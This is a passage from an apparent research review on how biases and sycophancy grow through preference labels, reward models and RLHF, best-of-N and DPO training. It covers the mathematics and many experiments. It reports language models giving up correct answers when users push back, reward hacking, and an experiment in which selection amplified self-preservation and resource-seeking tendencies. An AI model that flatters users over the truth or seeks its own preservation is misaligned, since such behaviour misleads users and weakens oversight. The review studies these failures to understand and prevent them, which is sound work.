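A bias rate of 95% can rise by only 5 points, so a strong bias can look stable because it has little room to increase. The maximum amplification score also depends on the data. At p = 0.9, it is 0.1. Liu and colleagues used eight unbalanced mixtures from 10% to 90%, for which the highest possible average score is 0.25, so an average of 0.15 is 60% of the maximum. A trait score that starts above 85 can never meet the 15-point rule.

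Log-odds remove some of this distortion. A rise from 90% to 95% is 0.75 in log-odds, the same as a rise from 50% to 68%. But log-odds exaggerate small changes near 0% and 100%. Going from one biased answer in a thousand to two is a change of 0.69, which could come from a single answer.

### When the judge changes

A judge with a constant leaning distorts the level of a bias more than its trend, but changing judges halfway through a series can create a trend or hide one. Newer judges are not always stricter, although researchers sometimes assume they are. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, scored a fixed set of research proposals with old and new versions of three open models. The new Qwen was clearly more lenient, and the other two models gave no firm evidence of becoming stricter. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found no consistent direction even within one family. On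 exam essays, the update from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 shifted scores by 45 points one way, and the next update shifted them by 133 points the other way, about two thirds of a grade step on each of five criteria. An upgrade may not improve accuracy either. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), none of nine comparisons between successive MiniMax judges showed a significant difference in accuracy.

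The safest course is to keep every round's answers and score them all with one fixed judge. If that is impossible, Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls on a fixed set of examples. The audit shows whether the judge's zero point has shifted, or whether it ranks the examples differently or no longer distinguishes between them. Subtracting the shift corrects the scores in the first case, but not when the ranking has changed.

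### Luck

Chance can affect the result of a multi-round experiment both in training the first, seeded model and in the rounds that follow. Roe and colleagues took settings in which supervised fine-tuning had amplified a trait and reran them with new random seeds. When they kept the same seeded model, 43 of 170 reruns amplified the trait again. When they retrained the seeded model as well, only 1 of 170 did. This is partly because many of the retrained models hardly had a trait to amplify. For some traits, two more training examples were enough to turn a weak trait into a strong one. Still, rerunning only the later rounds would have made amplification look far more repeatable than it was.

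Bias scores can also vary by chance between runs of the same test. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026) ran a Filipino bias test repeatedly with different random seeds. On one prompt, two runs of a model gave the most extreme score possible, −1.00, although its average over all runs was 0.07.

### Multiple-choice tests

Multiple-choice tests are inexpensive and easy to repeat, but they can miss changes that appear in free text. Liu and colleagues trained models that ranged from almost complete agreement with one US party to almost complete agreement with the other, yet scores on BBQ and CrowS-Pairs, two standard tests of social stereotypes, barely changed. A stable score on a standard benchmark is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed, though this result doesn't prove the tests are faulty, since party opinions and stereotypes are different things.

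Multiple-choice scores can also change for reasons that have little to do with opinions. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, the relation between the data and the agreement score mostly reversed too. The models had partly learned to prefer high or low option numbers. *BiAxisBias* (2026) treats such effects as a property of the measuring instrument, and varies the test conditions while keeping the stereotypes fixed.

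The same answers can yield different scores, depending on the formula. Many BBQ questions give too little information, so the right answer is "unknown". Suppose a model answers 1,000 such questions and gives "unknown" 900 times, the stereotyped answer 60 times and the opposite answer 40 times. Dividing the difference between the last two counts by their total gives (60 − 40)/100, or 0.20. BBQ's own score for these questions multiplies that by the error rate of 10%, which gives 0.02. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some studies use the original formulas and others define their own, which limits comparison between them.

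### What to report for each round

A sound study reports five things for every round: the bias, the quality of the text, its diversity, the same figures for a control run, and the spread over several seeds. Diversity needs its own measure because a model can express a trait in many ways or by repeating one phrase. Roe and colleagues use the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next words or word fragments at each step. It also helps to know how far the bias score moves when nothing relevant has changed. *Lost in Translation* (2026) calls this the noise floor and uses it to compare bias scores across languages, and the same method is easy to apply across rounds. The table compares three studies of repeated training.

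| Study | Bias | Quality | Diversity | Human-text control | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Wu and colleagues | Classifier | Gibberish score, perplexity | None | None | One run per version |
| Wang, Cai and colleagues | Classifier, accuracy gap | Gibberish score, knowledge test | None | Yes | None reported |
| Roe and colleagues | Trait score | Coherence, perplexity | Branching factor | None | Ten reruns of selected cases |

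Some of the gaps exist because training many models is expensive. Ten rounds with five seeds, plus a control run for each seed, require 100 trained models. Wang, Wu and colleagues chose GPT-2 because they had 66 versions to train.

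## How a tilt in the labels becomes a tilt in behaviour

A reward model that slightly prefers agreement can produce a policy that agrees with the user most of the time. Shapira and colleagues work out how this happens for sycophancy, the failing that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. They first take the reward as given and calculate how optimising it changes the policy, then ask which labels would produce such a reward. The mathematics applies to any trait, but their running example is a prompt in which the user holds a false belief and each answer either agrees with the belief or corrects it.

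### From the reward to the policy

The ideal policy multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and divides by Z. Call e^(r/β) the answer's weight, w, and let g be 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects. Then

(agreement after training) − (agreement before) = Cov(g, w) / Z,

where the covariance is taken over answers from the reference model. It is positive when agreeing answers tend to have above-average weights. Z is the average weight and always positive, so a trait becomes more common exactly when it correlates, under the reference model, with the exponential of the reward.

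The proof subtracts agreement before training from agreement after training. Agreement after training is (average of g × w) / Z. Agreement before training is the average of g, which equals (average of g) × (average of w) / Z because Z is the average of w. The difference is the covariance of g and w divided by Z.

For a yes-or-no trait the formula becomes

change = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where p is the share of the reference model's answers that agree, m₁ is the average weight of those answers and m₀ is the average weight of the corrections. Take the numbers of the egg example, with p at 20% and rewards of 1 for agreeing answers and 0 for corrections. With β = 1 the weights are 2.72 and 1, Z is 1.34, and the change is 0.16 × 1.72 / 1.34, or about 20 points, which gives the same 40% as before. With β = 1/3 the agreeing answers have a weight of 20.1 and agreement rises to 83%.

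The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 50% and close to zero when the reference model almost always or almost never agrees. Optimisation moves probability between agreeing and disagreeing answers, and it changes little if either group is nearly empty and the weights are moderate. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes, is effectively safe from amplification, but this holds only for moderate weights. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, which becomes enormous when β is small enough. The table shows the share of agreeing answers after training, again with rewards of 1 and 0.

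| Agreement in the reference model | β = 1 | β = 1/3 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% | 96% |
| 1% | 3% | 17% | 99.6% |
| 20% | 40% | 83% | 99.98% |
| 50% | 73% | 95% | over 99.99% |

A model can also abandon a correct answer it was confident in when a user suggests a wrong one. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open models from five families on multiple-choice questions. It measured how strongly each model favoured the right answer over a wrong one before any user intervened, then had a user suggest the wrong one. When the suggestion came in the same message as the question, the models switched on only a few percent of the questions they were surest about. When the user made the same suggestion after the model had answered, the models that had gone through post-training (everything after the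 initial text prediction) gave up between 61% and 100% of their correct answers. The OLMo-2 models gave up all the correct answers they were surest about.

In the formula, p is the probability that the model agrees after the user has spoken, so it can be high even if the model would never make the mistake unprompted. These results compare questions within finished models rather than one model before and after training, so they don't test the p(1 − p) factor. But they do suggest that a model's confidence in facts is a poor guide to p in conversation.

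### Averages and extremes

When optimisation is weak, the exponential is close to a straight line and the formula simplifies to

change ≈ p(1 − p) × (reward gap) / β.

The reward gap is the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of corrections. With p at 20%, a gap of 1 and β = 10, the approximation gives a rise of 1.6 percentage points and the exact formula gives 1.65. In this regime, the sign of the gap determines whether agreement rises or falls, and the gap is easy to estimate because it depends only on averages.

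Stronger optimisation gives more weight to the best-scoring answers, so average rewards can mislead. Shapira and colleagues give a counterexample that can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 95% of corrections have a reward of 0 and the other 5%, the brilliant ones, have a reward of 3. The average correction scores 0.15, which is 0.85 less than an agreeing answer. If 20% of answers agree at the start, agreement rises to 26% at β = 1. It falls to 8% under the stronger optimisation of β = 0.5, because each brilliant correction now has a weight of 403 and each agreeing answer a weight of 7. Similarly, a few unusually persuasive sycophantic answers can come to dominate a policy's output even when the average reward favours correction.

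Best-of-N has the same structure. With U again the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher,

change = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)).

Here too the direction can change as selection gets stronger. Suppose the agreeing answers are 20% of the total and lie between the 75th and 95th percentiles of reward, with only corrections above and below them. The best of N answers falls in that band with probability 0.95^N − 0.75^N, which is 50% for N = 4, 43% for N = 16 and 4% for N = 64. The result of a test at one value of N or β may therefore not hold at another.

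### From the labels to the reward gap

Only some of the preference pairs can create a gap between agreeing answers and corrections. If both answers in a pair agree with the user, the label affects which of the two scores higher, but adding a constant to the reward of every agreeing answer would leave that pair's fit unchanged. The gap depends on mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees and the other corrects. Shapira and colleagues summarise those with a single number,

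B = average of log(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs,

where P is the probability that raters choose the agreeing answer, and the answers come from the reference model. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a choice equal the difference between the two rewards. Averaging over mixed pairs makes the left side B and the right side the reward gap, so if the model fits the raters' preferences perfectly, the two are equal.

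If raters are evenly split between agreement and correction, and their probability of choosing agreement in every mixed pair rises from 0.50 to 0.53, the reward gap becomes 0.12. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk imagined a tilt of this size for strained raters. At β = 0.1, the policy's log-odds of agreement rise by ten times the reward gap, which multiplies the odds by 3.3. A reference model that agreed half the time would agree 77% of the time after training, and one that agreed 20% of the time would agree 45% of the time. At 0.56, about the most that any single feature shifted choices in Sharma and colleagues' analysis, the model that started at 50% would agree 92% of the time. In all these cases the reward model matches the raters' preferences accurately, and the tilt grows because the reward gap is divided by a β smaller than 1.

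B can be negative even when the agreeing answer wins most comparisons. Suppose that raters choose the agreeing answer with probability 0.60 in 90% of mixed pairs and 0.01 in the remaining 10%, where the agreement is outrageous. They then choose it in 54% of comparisons overall. The log-odds are +0.41 for the common pairs and −4.60 for the rare ones, and their average is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09. The reward model will therefore score corrections higher on average.

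Whether agreement falls, as the negative average suggests, depends on β. If the 0.01 pairs all involve the same outrageous tenth of the agreeing answers, the policy can stop giving those and favour the milder ones. From a starting point of 20%, agreement then falls only when β is above about 10, and by less than 0.05 percentage points. At β = 1 it rises to 25%. For training at ordinary strength, the crude win count happens to give the right direction in this example, while the average log-odds gives the wrong one.

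B measures a preference for whatever the user believes, rather than for one side of a debate, so it can be positive both for prompts that praise a policy and for prompts that condemn it. A dataset balanced between supporters and opponents of the policy would still teach the reward model to favour agreement.

Real preferences may not fit the Bradley-Terry model at all, since it can't represent a cycle. In another of the paper's counterexamples, raters nearly always prefer answer b to d and d to c, yet they usually prefer c to b. B is +0.32 for these preferences, but the best-fitting reward has a gap of −0.07. For such cases Shapira and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee:

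reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)).

Here ε is the average error in the fitted probabilities on mixed pairs, and every true and fitted probability lies between δ and 1 − δ. If δ is 10%, an average error of 3 percentage points could cancel a B of 0.33, the tilt of labels that favour agreement 58% of the time. For the 53% tilt, the guarantee holds only if the average error stays below about 1.1 points. This is a worst-case bound, and the gap may well be positive when the error is larger, but the theory is least secure for small tilts, which would also be the hardest to notice.

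The equality between B and the gap also assumes unlimited data. If a dataset contains 100 mixed pairs and raters favour agreement 53% of the time, the agreeing answers will lose more than half of those pairs about one time in four, by chance. It takes around 1,100 mixed pairs for a 3-point tilt to be two standard errors from an even split. A large dataset can easily have fewer than that on a given kind of question.

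### What the experiments found

To see how common positive reward gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, mostly from TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, and added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user suggested an answer while admitting doubt, and in others the user challenged the model's first reply and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing answers by telling a model to support the user's stance and never correct it, and 64 correcting answers by telling the same model to put accuracy first. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers.

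The average reward was higher for agreement on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The figure was similar across the three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier reply. A reward model whose scores did not depend on agreement would still score it higher about half the time because of sampling noise, so these models mostly scored correction higher. However, on a substantial minority of prompts, they gave the wrong response a higher reward.

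The instructions are the weakest part of the design. The theory defines the gap over answers the reference model gives without such instructions, but a model told never to correct the user may be sycophantic in a much cruder way, and may also write more warmly or with fewer hedges. The paper acknowledges that the reward models may have responded to such differences in style, and that the experiment did not control for length or emotional tone. Some prompts also contain no false belief. In one of the listed templates the user suggests the correct answer, and one of the illustrated prompts asks for the model's favourite colour.

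A second experiment addresses part of this objection. The researchers divided the prompts by the sign of the measured gap and applied best-of-N to a different model, a version of Llama 3 after supervised fine-tuning, which answered without special instructions. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts with a positive gap and decreased on those with a negative one, so the gap measured on artificial answers predicted the direction of the change for natural ones. Because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the best-of-N answers, the experiment could show whether the gap carries over from one set of answers to another, but not whether that reward model is representative of those in commercial use.

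*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports a test with a newer reward model from the Skywork family. Rejection sampling with this reward model made already sycophantic models more sycophantic, but it suppressed reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward.

Shapira and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned Llama with a public model trained with PPO from the same starting point. The PPO model was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts. This can happen even when the gap is positive on only a minority of prompts, because the formula weights each prompt by p(1 − p) and by the size of its gap. Suppose 35% of prompts start at 50% agreement with a gap of +1, and the other 65% start at 5% with a gap of −1. At β = 1, overall agreement rises by 6 points. The PPO model may also have been trained on a different reward from the ones tested, so the comparison is only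 loosely connected to the measured gaps.

These tests all start with reward models that have already been trained. None of them involves fitting a reward model to labels with a known tilt, so only the proof supports the step from B to the reward gap.

### A real training run

The formulas describe a policy that has reached the exact optimum. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested what a tilted reward does during training, before the policy reaches that optimum. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, and a language model graded its answers on 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. Each value had one rubric that emphasised it and one that emphasised its opposite. The prompt for writing the rubrics never mentioned sycophancy, but some of the rubrics favoured it anyway. The rubric that emphasised supportiveness, for instance, marked answers down for challenging the user's position.

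After 1,000 training steps, the models trained on the emphasised values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The rate was higher with the emphasised value than with its opposite for all 20 values. The average difference grew throughout training, from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.1 at step 250, 1.7 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000, as the theory predicts for a fixed reward under increasing optimisation.

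The effect is also small, equivalent to multiplying the odds of agreement by 1.13, and the researchers had searched for values likely to produce it. With 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions. The researchers did not measure the judge's reward gap on the policy's own answers, so it is unclear whether 2.95 points is more or less than the formula would give. The curve had not flattened by the last step, so it is also unclear how far it would have gone.

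### Sycophancy from labels that favour correction

Under the theory, weak optimisation should reduce sycophancy if labels favour correction on mixed pairs. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found what looks like a counterexample in the public training data of OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. They asked the model factual questions it could answer, then had the user object in one of 11 ways, such as claiming to have checked a textbook. The model abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after DPO.

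They then had a judge model score every preference pair for agreement, following Shapira and colleagues' definition. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a false premise, that answer was chosen in only 10.6% of cases, compared with 87.3% when exactly one endorsed a true premise. On this evidence, the labels strongly favoured accuracy. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) examined the same data with judge models and probes, which look for a concept in a model's internal activity, and also found minimal sign of sycophancy.

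The sycophancy probably comes from 125,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs, for which the developers always took the chosen answer from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a tiny one. In the same objection test, the large model gave way 13.6% of the time and the tiny one 0.6%. When Blank and colleagues trained a model on these pairs alone, sycophancy rose to more than a third. When they swapped the labels, it fell to 0.6%, but the model also lost much of its accuracy. Across 15 models trained on answers from different pairs of teacher models, the log ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates.

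These findings don't affect the covariance result, which takes the reward as given, but they expose a limit in the account of where the reward comes from. That account treats each prompt separately, as though raters had compared answers to that very prompt. Conversations in which a user disputes a fact hardly occur in the OLMo 3 data, and a search found only 11. If the developers had applied their rule to such conversations, the answer that agreed with the user would have been chosen in about 96% of mixed pairs, because nearly all such answers would have come from the large model. DPO seems to have learned a general difference between the large model and the small one, and the student then behaved accordingly in situations no pair had covered. Anyone who audits a dataset by computing B on its own prompts could miss this.

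Some sycophancy also appears before preference training. Yao and colleagues found that pretrained models mostly kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason, but models that had been through supervised fine-tuning already changed theirs more often. The tendency grew at every later stage in the OLMo-2 family, while DPO reduced it in the Tülu 3 family. Results for other pairs of models are equally mixed. According to *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), sycophancy rose 3.6-fold when developers turned Mistral into Zephyr with DPO, and fell roughly tenfold between Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, which share the same pretrained weights. The formulas allow both increases and decreases, so these results can't count as evidence for the formulas without a measurement of each reward.

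### Raters who wrote the question

Raters may favour an answer that agrees with a false belief because they find it kinder or more supportive, even if they know better. Or they may hold the same belief themselves and think the answer is correct. Shapira and colleagues reason that the second cause should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also compares the answers, because that person is sure to share any misconceptions in the prompt. They conjecture that labels collected this way produce more sycophantic rewards and policies than labels from independent raters.

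They did not test the conjecture, and nobody appears to have published a direct test. The nearest evidence is in the datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared. Chatbot Arena, where people vote on replies to their own prompts, most favoured agreement with invalid moral and interpersonal claims. The preference for agreement there also grew with the importance of the user's claim, from 7.8 points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes. In HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers choose as if they had written the request, it shrank from 12.5 points to 2.9. Both patterns fit the conjecture. But over all claims, HH-RLHF favoured agreement slightly more than Chatbot Arena did, and the datasets differ in many ways besides who does the rating.

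A proper test would be cheap by the field's standards. Researchers could collect prompts that contain common misconceptions, generate one set of answers, and have each prompt's author and a stranger label the same pairs of answers. The difference in B between the two sets of labels would be the effect of authorship.

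## How bias spreads when biased answers are also better answers

A dataset can favour a trait that every rater dislikes, because a preference label records which answer won but not why. If a model's better answers tend to mention a certain brand, answers that mention the brand will tend to win, even though raters chose them for their quality. Statisticians call this confounding, when two things vary together and we can't tell from the outcomes alone which one mattered. The longer answers that won 80% of comparisons because they were more complete are a simple example.

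Suppose half of a model's answers are good and half are bad, and that 80% of the good ones mention a particular brand but only 20% of the bad ones do. Raters ignore the brand. They choose a good answer over a bad one 90% of the time and choose at random when both are good or both are bad. Among pairs in which only one answer mentions the brand, the brand answer is good and its rival bad in 64%, the two are of equal quality in 32%, and the brand answer is bad and its rival good in 4%. The brand answer therefore wins 0.64 × 0.9 + 0.32 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 0.1, or 74% of the time.

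The bias can now reach the policy through the reward or through the answers. A reward model that detects the brand but not quality would score answers containing the brand 1.05 points higher, the log-odds of 74%. A perfect reward model would ignore the brand and score good answers 2.20 points higher, the log-odds of 90%. The brand would still spread under the perfect model, because good answers tend to contain it. By the covariance result, a trait becomes more common whenever it correlates positively with the exponential of the reward, whatever the reason for the correlation.

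With β = 1, brand mentions rise from 50% to 74% under either reward model. With β = 0.1, they rise to over 99.99% under the reward model that can't measure quality and rewards brand mentions instead, but only to 80% under the perfect reward model, because only 80% of good answers mention the brand. Training can't push a trait past its share among the best answers unless the reward depends on the trait itself.

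*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) distinguishes causal attributes, such as factuality, which determine quality, from spurious attributes, such as formatting, which only correlate with preferences in the data. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) aims for a reward that stays the same when only spurious attributes change. The perfect reward model in the example meets that goal, but the brand still spreads.

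Prompts can also be confounded with preferences. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) considers people who rate answers to their own prompts. What these people ask about may be correlated with what they want from an answer. The paper's experiment varies how often the type of prompt matches the user's aim. When the two match 50% of the time, the prompt type is random and the confounding disappears.

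### An experiment with a built-in link

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) started with a version of Qwen2.5-7B that, on some prompts, gave either better answers that kept mentioning "AI" or worse answers that did not. The title refers to how a model in training shapes its own training data by writing the answers that raters compare. The model does not need to intend this, despite the word "tampering".

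The model wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the top and bottom answers to each prompt became the chosen and rejected answers in a preference pair. Only the chosen answer contained "AI" in 41.21% of pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.12%. When two answers differed in little else, though, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. The researchers also had 20 people pick the best and worst answers, which gave usable results for 993 prompts. Only the best answer contained "AI" in 36.05% of these results, and only the worst did in 1.31%.

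A reward model trained on GPT-4.1's labels came to favour the word "AI". On 1,000 new pairs with similar content, it scored the answer with "AI" higher 76.9% of the time, by an average of 0.61 points. PPO with this reward model raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 0.194 to 1.00. DPO on the same preference pairs also raised it to 1.00, and best-of-16 raised it from 0.20 to 0.60. The answers' win rate against the starting model rose too, so a developer who tracked only quality would have seen steady improvement.

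The figure of 1.00 is weak evidence of how strong the link was. The PPO runs used β = 0.001, and at that setting the formula for the ideal policy gives a bias rate of 100% for almost any positive reward gap. Even with β = 0.1, a gap of 0.61 would raise a bias rate of 19.4% to 99%.

Hahm and colleagues repeated the best-of-N test with nine other biases. Three were propaganda (sexism, populism and militarism), three promoted brands (Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike), and three were goals that could help an AI system pursue almost any other goal (preserving itself, acquiring resources and improving its own reasoning). All nine became more common. In 32% to 43% of pairs, depending on the bias, only the chosen answer showed the bias, while only the rejected answer did in at most 1.5%. In a version of the "AI" experiment built on Llama-3.1-8B, best-of-16 raised the bias rate from 24.4% to 78.2%.

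### Separating the reward from the answers

If the link between the word and quality drives the effect, weakening the link should weaken the effect. The researchers built one model whose "AI" answers were only slightly better than its others, and another whose "AI" answers were about as good as its others. Best-of-16 raised the bias rate from 11.0% to 33.2% in the first model but did not raise it in the second.

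A slight advantage can have a large effect because labels don't record how much better the chosen answer was. If a judge reliably notices a small difference, the labels look much as they would for a large one. Even with the weak link, "AI" appeared only in the chosen answer in 22.56% of pairs and only in the rejected answer in 0.66%. So when just one answer contained the word, it was the chosen one 97% of the time.

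Hahm and colleagues tested whether an unbiased reward would prevent the problem by running best-of-N with four public reward models that had not been trained on the skewed data. When two answers had similar content, all four models scored the one without "AI" higher in 70% to 87% of cases. Yet the bias rate rose with all four. With the Skywork model, including the word lowered an answer's score by about 4.5 points when the content was similar. But the starting model's "AI" answers still scored 31 points higher on average than its other answers, because they were much better.

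Most of the bias in the main experiment probably also came from the content of the answers rather than the word "AI" itself. The reward model trained on the skewed pairs scored the starting model's "AI" answers an average of 8.5 points higher than its other answers. In the test with similar content, the word itself was worth 0.61 points, or about 7% of that gap. This is a rough estimate, because a competent model wrote all the answers in that test and the word may be worth more or less in a poor answer.

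To isolate the effect of the reward, the researchers also trained two clean models, in which "AI" answers were not systematically better. They used PPO with rewards learned from the skewed pairs. At the point in training with the highest win rate, the bias rate had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% in the model based on Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the one based on Llama-3.2-3B. A skewed reward can therefore introduce a bias into a model whose "AI" answers were not systematically better, but the effect was much smaller than in the main experiment. The Llama result is also uncertain, because with 500 test prompts, the number used in the main experiment, a rise of 4 points is close to what chance could produce.

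A small share of pairs with the link may be enough to amplify the bias. When Hahm and colleagues combined such pairs with ordinary HH-RLHF data, amplification appeared once the pairs made up 5% of the total, and it was about as strong as with the original skewed dataset. This fits the theory, in which the reward gap depends only on pairs where just one answer mentions "AI". If the other 95% of the data contains few of these pairs, it does little to counteract the link.

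### How close selection comes to its limit

In the main experiment the link held only on certain prompts. The researchers also tested a model in which it held on all of them. Suppose a share p of a model's answers are biased and a biased answer always beats an unbiased one. Best-of-N then returns an unbiased answer only if all N draws are unbiased, so the bias rate is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

The table compares this ceiling, with p set to the measured starting rate of 45.4%, with the bias rates that the researchers found.

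| N | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured bias rate | 45.4% | 65.0% | 81.6% | 93.6% | 97.2% |
| Ceiling | 45.4% | 70.2% | 91.1% | 99.2% | over 99.9% |

The measured rates stay below the ceiling, by up to 9.5 points at N = 4. The reward model may have scored some unbiased answers higher because they were better, but the gap doesn't prove that this happened often. The formula assumes that p is the same for every prompt, and the true ceiling is lower if p varies. For example, if 65% of answers were biased on half of the prompts and 26% on the other half, the ceiling at N = 4 would be 84%, much closer to the measured rate.

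By the same formula, best-of-16 could raise the share of answers with a rare trait from 10% to at most 81%, or from 1% to at most 15%.

### Do such links arise by themselves?

The main objection to these experiments is that the researchers built the link into the model. Hahm and colleagues say it is an open question whether the same thing happens in ordinary training. One way to judge how realistic their link is is to compare it with associations in real data. The table uses pairs in which only one answer has the trait, and its last two rows come from the sample of Skywork training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined.

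| Data | Trait | Share won by the answer with the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, GPT-4.1 labels | "AI" | 99.7% |
| Main experiment, human labels | "AI" | 96.5% |
| Weak link | "AI" | 97.2% |
| Negligible link | "AI" | 38.4% |
| Skywork | Lists | 65.5% |
| Skywork | Jargon | 54.4% |

Even the "weak" link is far stronger than either link in the Skywork data, though the comparison isn't exact, because pairing the best of four answers with the worst produces more lopsided results than pairing answers at random. The experiments tested nothing between 38% and 97%.

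Weaker links could still matter under strong optimisation. Suppose a trait wins 65.5% of such pairs and appears in 20% of the reference model's answers. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy would show the trait in 99% of its answers if the reward model attributed the whole advantage to it. If the reward model attributed only 7% of the advantage to the trait, roughly the share for "AI" in the main experiment, that reward alone would raise the trait's frequency to 28%. How dangerous a natural link is therefore depends heavily on how well the reward model measures quality directly.

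Moderate associations are common. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to find recurring differences between the two answers in a pair, without deciding in advance what to look for. They then estimated how much more or less likely an answer was to win with each feature, holding length constant. In Chatbot Arena, answers with headings, lists and bold type were 19 percentage points more likely to win, and refusals were 31 points less likely. The researchers can't tell whether these features caused the raters' choices, but they point out that a model can learn a feature either way.

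The source of the answers also determined what a model could learn from the labels. In PRISM, where 21 models wrote the answers, pairs differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers to each prompt, with instructions to express diverse values, and those answers differed more in content. This supports the premise that models shape their own preference data by writing the answers, but it doesn't show that their biased answers are usually the better ones.

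OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in deployed models. The company had trained ChatGPT to offer a playful "Nerdy" personality, and in 76.2% of the datasets in an internal audit, the reward for that style tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". During training, these mentions also increased at nearly the same relative rate in samples without the Nerdy instructions, even though the reward applied only to samples with them.

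Nobody had set out to reward goblins, so this is good evidence that an unplanned link can remain in a released product. But the audit compared answers to the same task with and without creatures, and those answers may also have differed in playfulness, so it does not show whether answers scored higher because of the creatures or because of the playful writing around them.

### Truthfulness and political lean

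Hahm and colleagues also cite an older finding as a sign that good qualities can come with unintended ones. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets of facts and falsehoods and three sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models, for a total of 12 combinations. They then scored 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written to match in topic, style and length. In 11 of the 12 combinations, left-leaning statements received the higher average reward. Larger models usually leaned further left.

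Fulay and colleagues checked two simple explanations for the lean but left its cause open. Political content made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and the lean remained after they removed it. They also trained a crude model that uses only three-word sequences, to test whether true and left-leaning statements shared superficial wording. It reproduced the lean on only one dataset, which consisted of true and false statements written by language models.

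Accuracy and political lean may go together on some issues. Left-leaning statements had the clearest advantage on topics such as climate, energy and labour unions, while right-leaning statements scored higher on taxes. On climate science, part of the lean could reflect the evidence, in which case a neutral score would be the wrong target. Evidence can't easily explain a preference about labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values. The study also did not train the same models towards another goal, so it can't establish that training for truth caused the lean.

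Another possibility is that the lean came from pretraining. All 12 combinations used Pythia, so they may have shared its associations. Christian and colleagues showed that reward models inherit values from the models they start from, and they offer this result as an answer to the question that Fulay and colleagues left open. They also found that the difference between Llama and Gemma in preferring "freedom" or "love" generally grew with model size, much as the political lean did in the earlier study. But they did not test political statements. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports that pretraining collections contain 1.7 to 2.7 times as much politically aligned content as the datasets for later training. Pretraining is therefore a plausible source, but the amount of text doesn't establish how much each stage contributes.

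*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) makes the stronger claim in its title. It reviews many studies in which most leading models leaned left on polarised topics, but some of those studies also found right-leaning positions on certain topics. These exceptions and the tax result count against the idea that training for good qualities must always produce a uniform lean.

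Traits can also be linked inside the model without appearing together in the training data. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics with measured, factually defensible answers. Right-leaning answers shifted the model to the right on most of the other subjects tested, including criminal justice and the environment, and left-leaning answers shifted it to the left. Putting five of the training examples in the original model's prompt shifted it in the same direction, but less, which suggests that the association existed before fine-tuning.

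The model also became more willing to give extreme answers in general, so not all of the change was ideological. After training on the right-leaning economics answers, a judge's score for the extremity of its answers rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on questions designed to draw out hard-right views, and from 0.11 to 0.31 on questions designed to draw out hard-left views.

Graham and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, so their result doesn't show that preference labels would have the same effect. If preference labels did, a dataset in which the better economics answers happened to favour free markets could also shift a model's views on criminal justice. An audit of the labels would not find that second bias, because criminal justice would not appear in any pair.

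## What training does with a mixture of majority and minority opinions

Suppose a developer asks a fair sample of the public to compare two answers to a question about gun control, and 70% prefer answer A while 30% prefer answer B. If the labels are meant to measure public opinion, these data are not skewed. Training can still produce a model that gives answer A almost every time.

### From 70% of raters to 99.98% of answers

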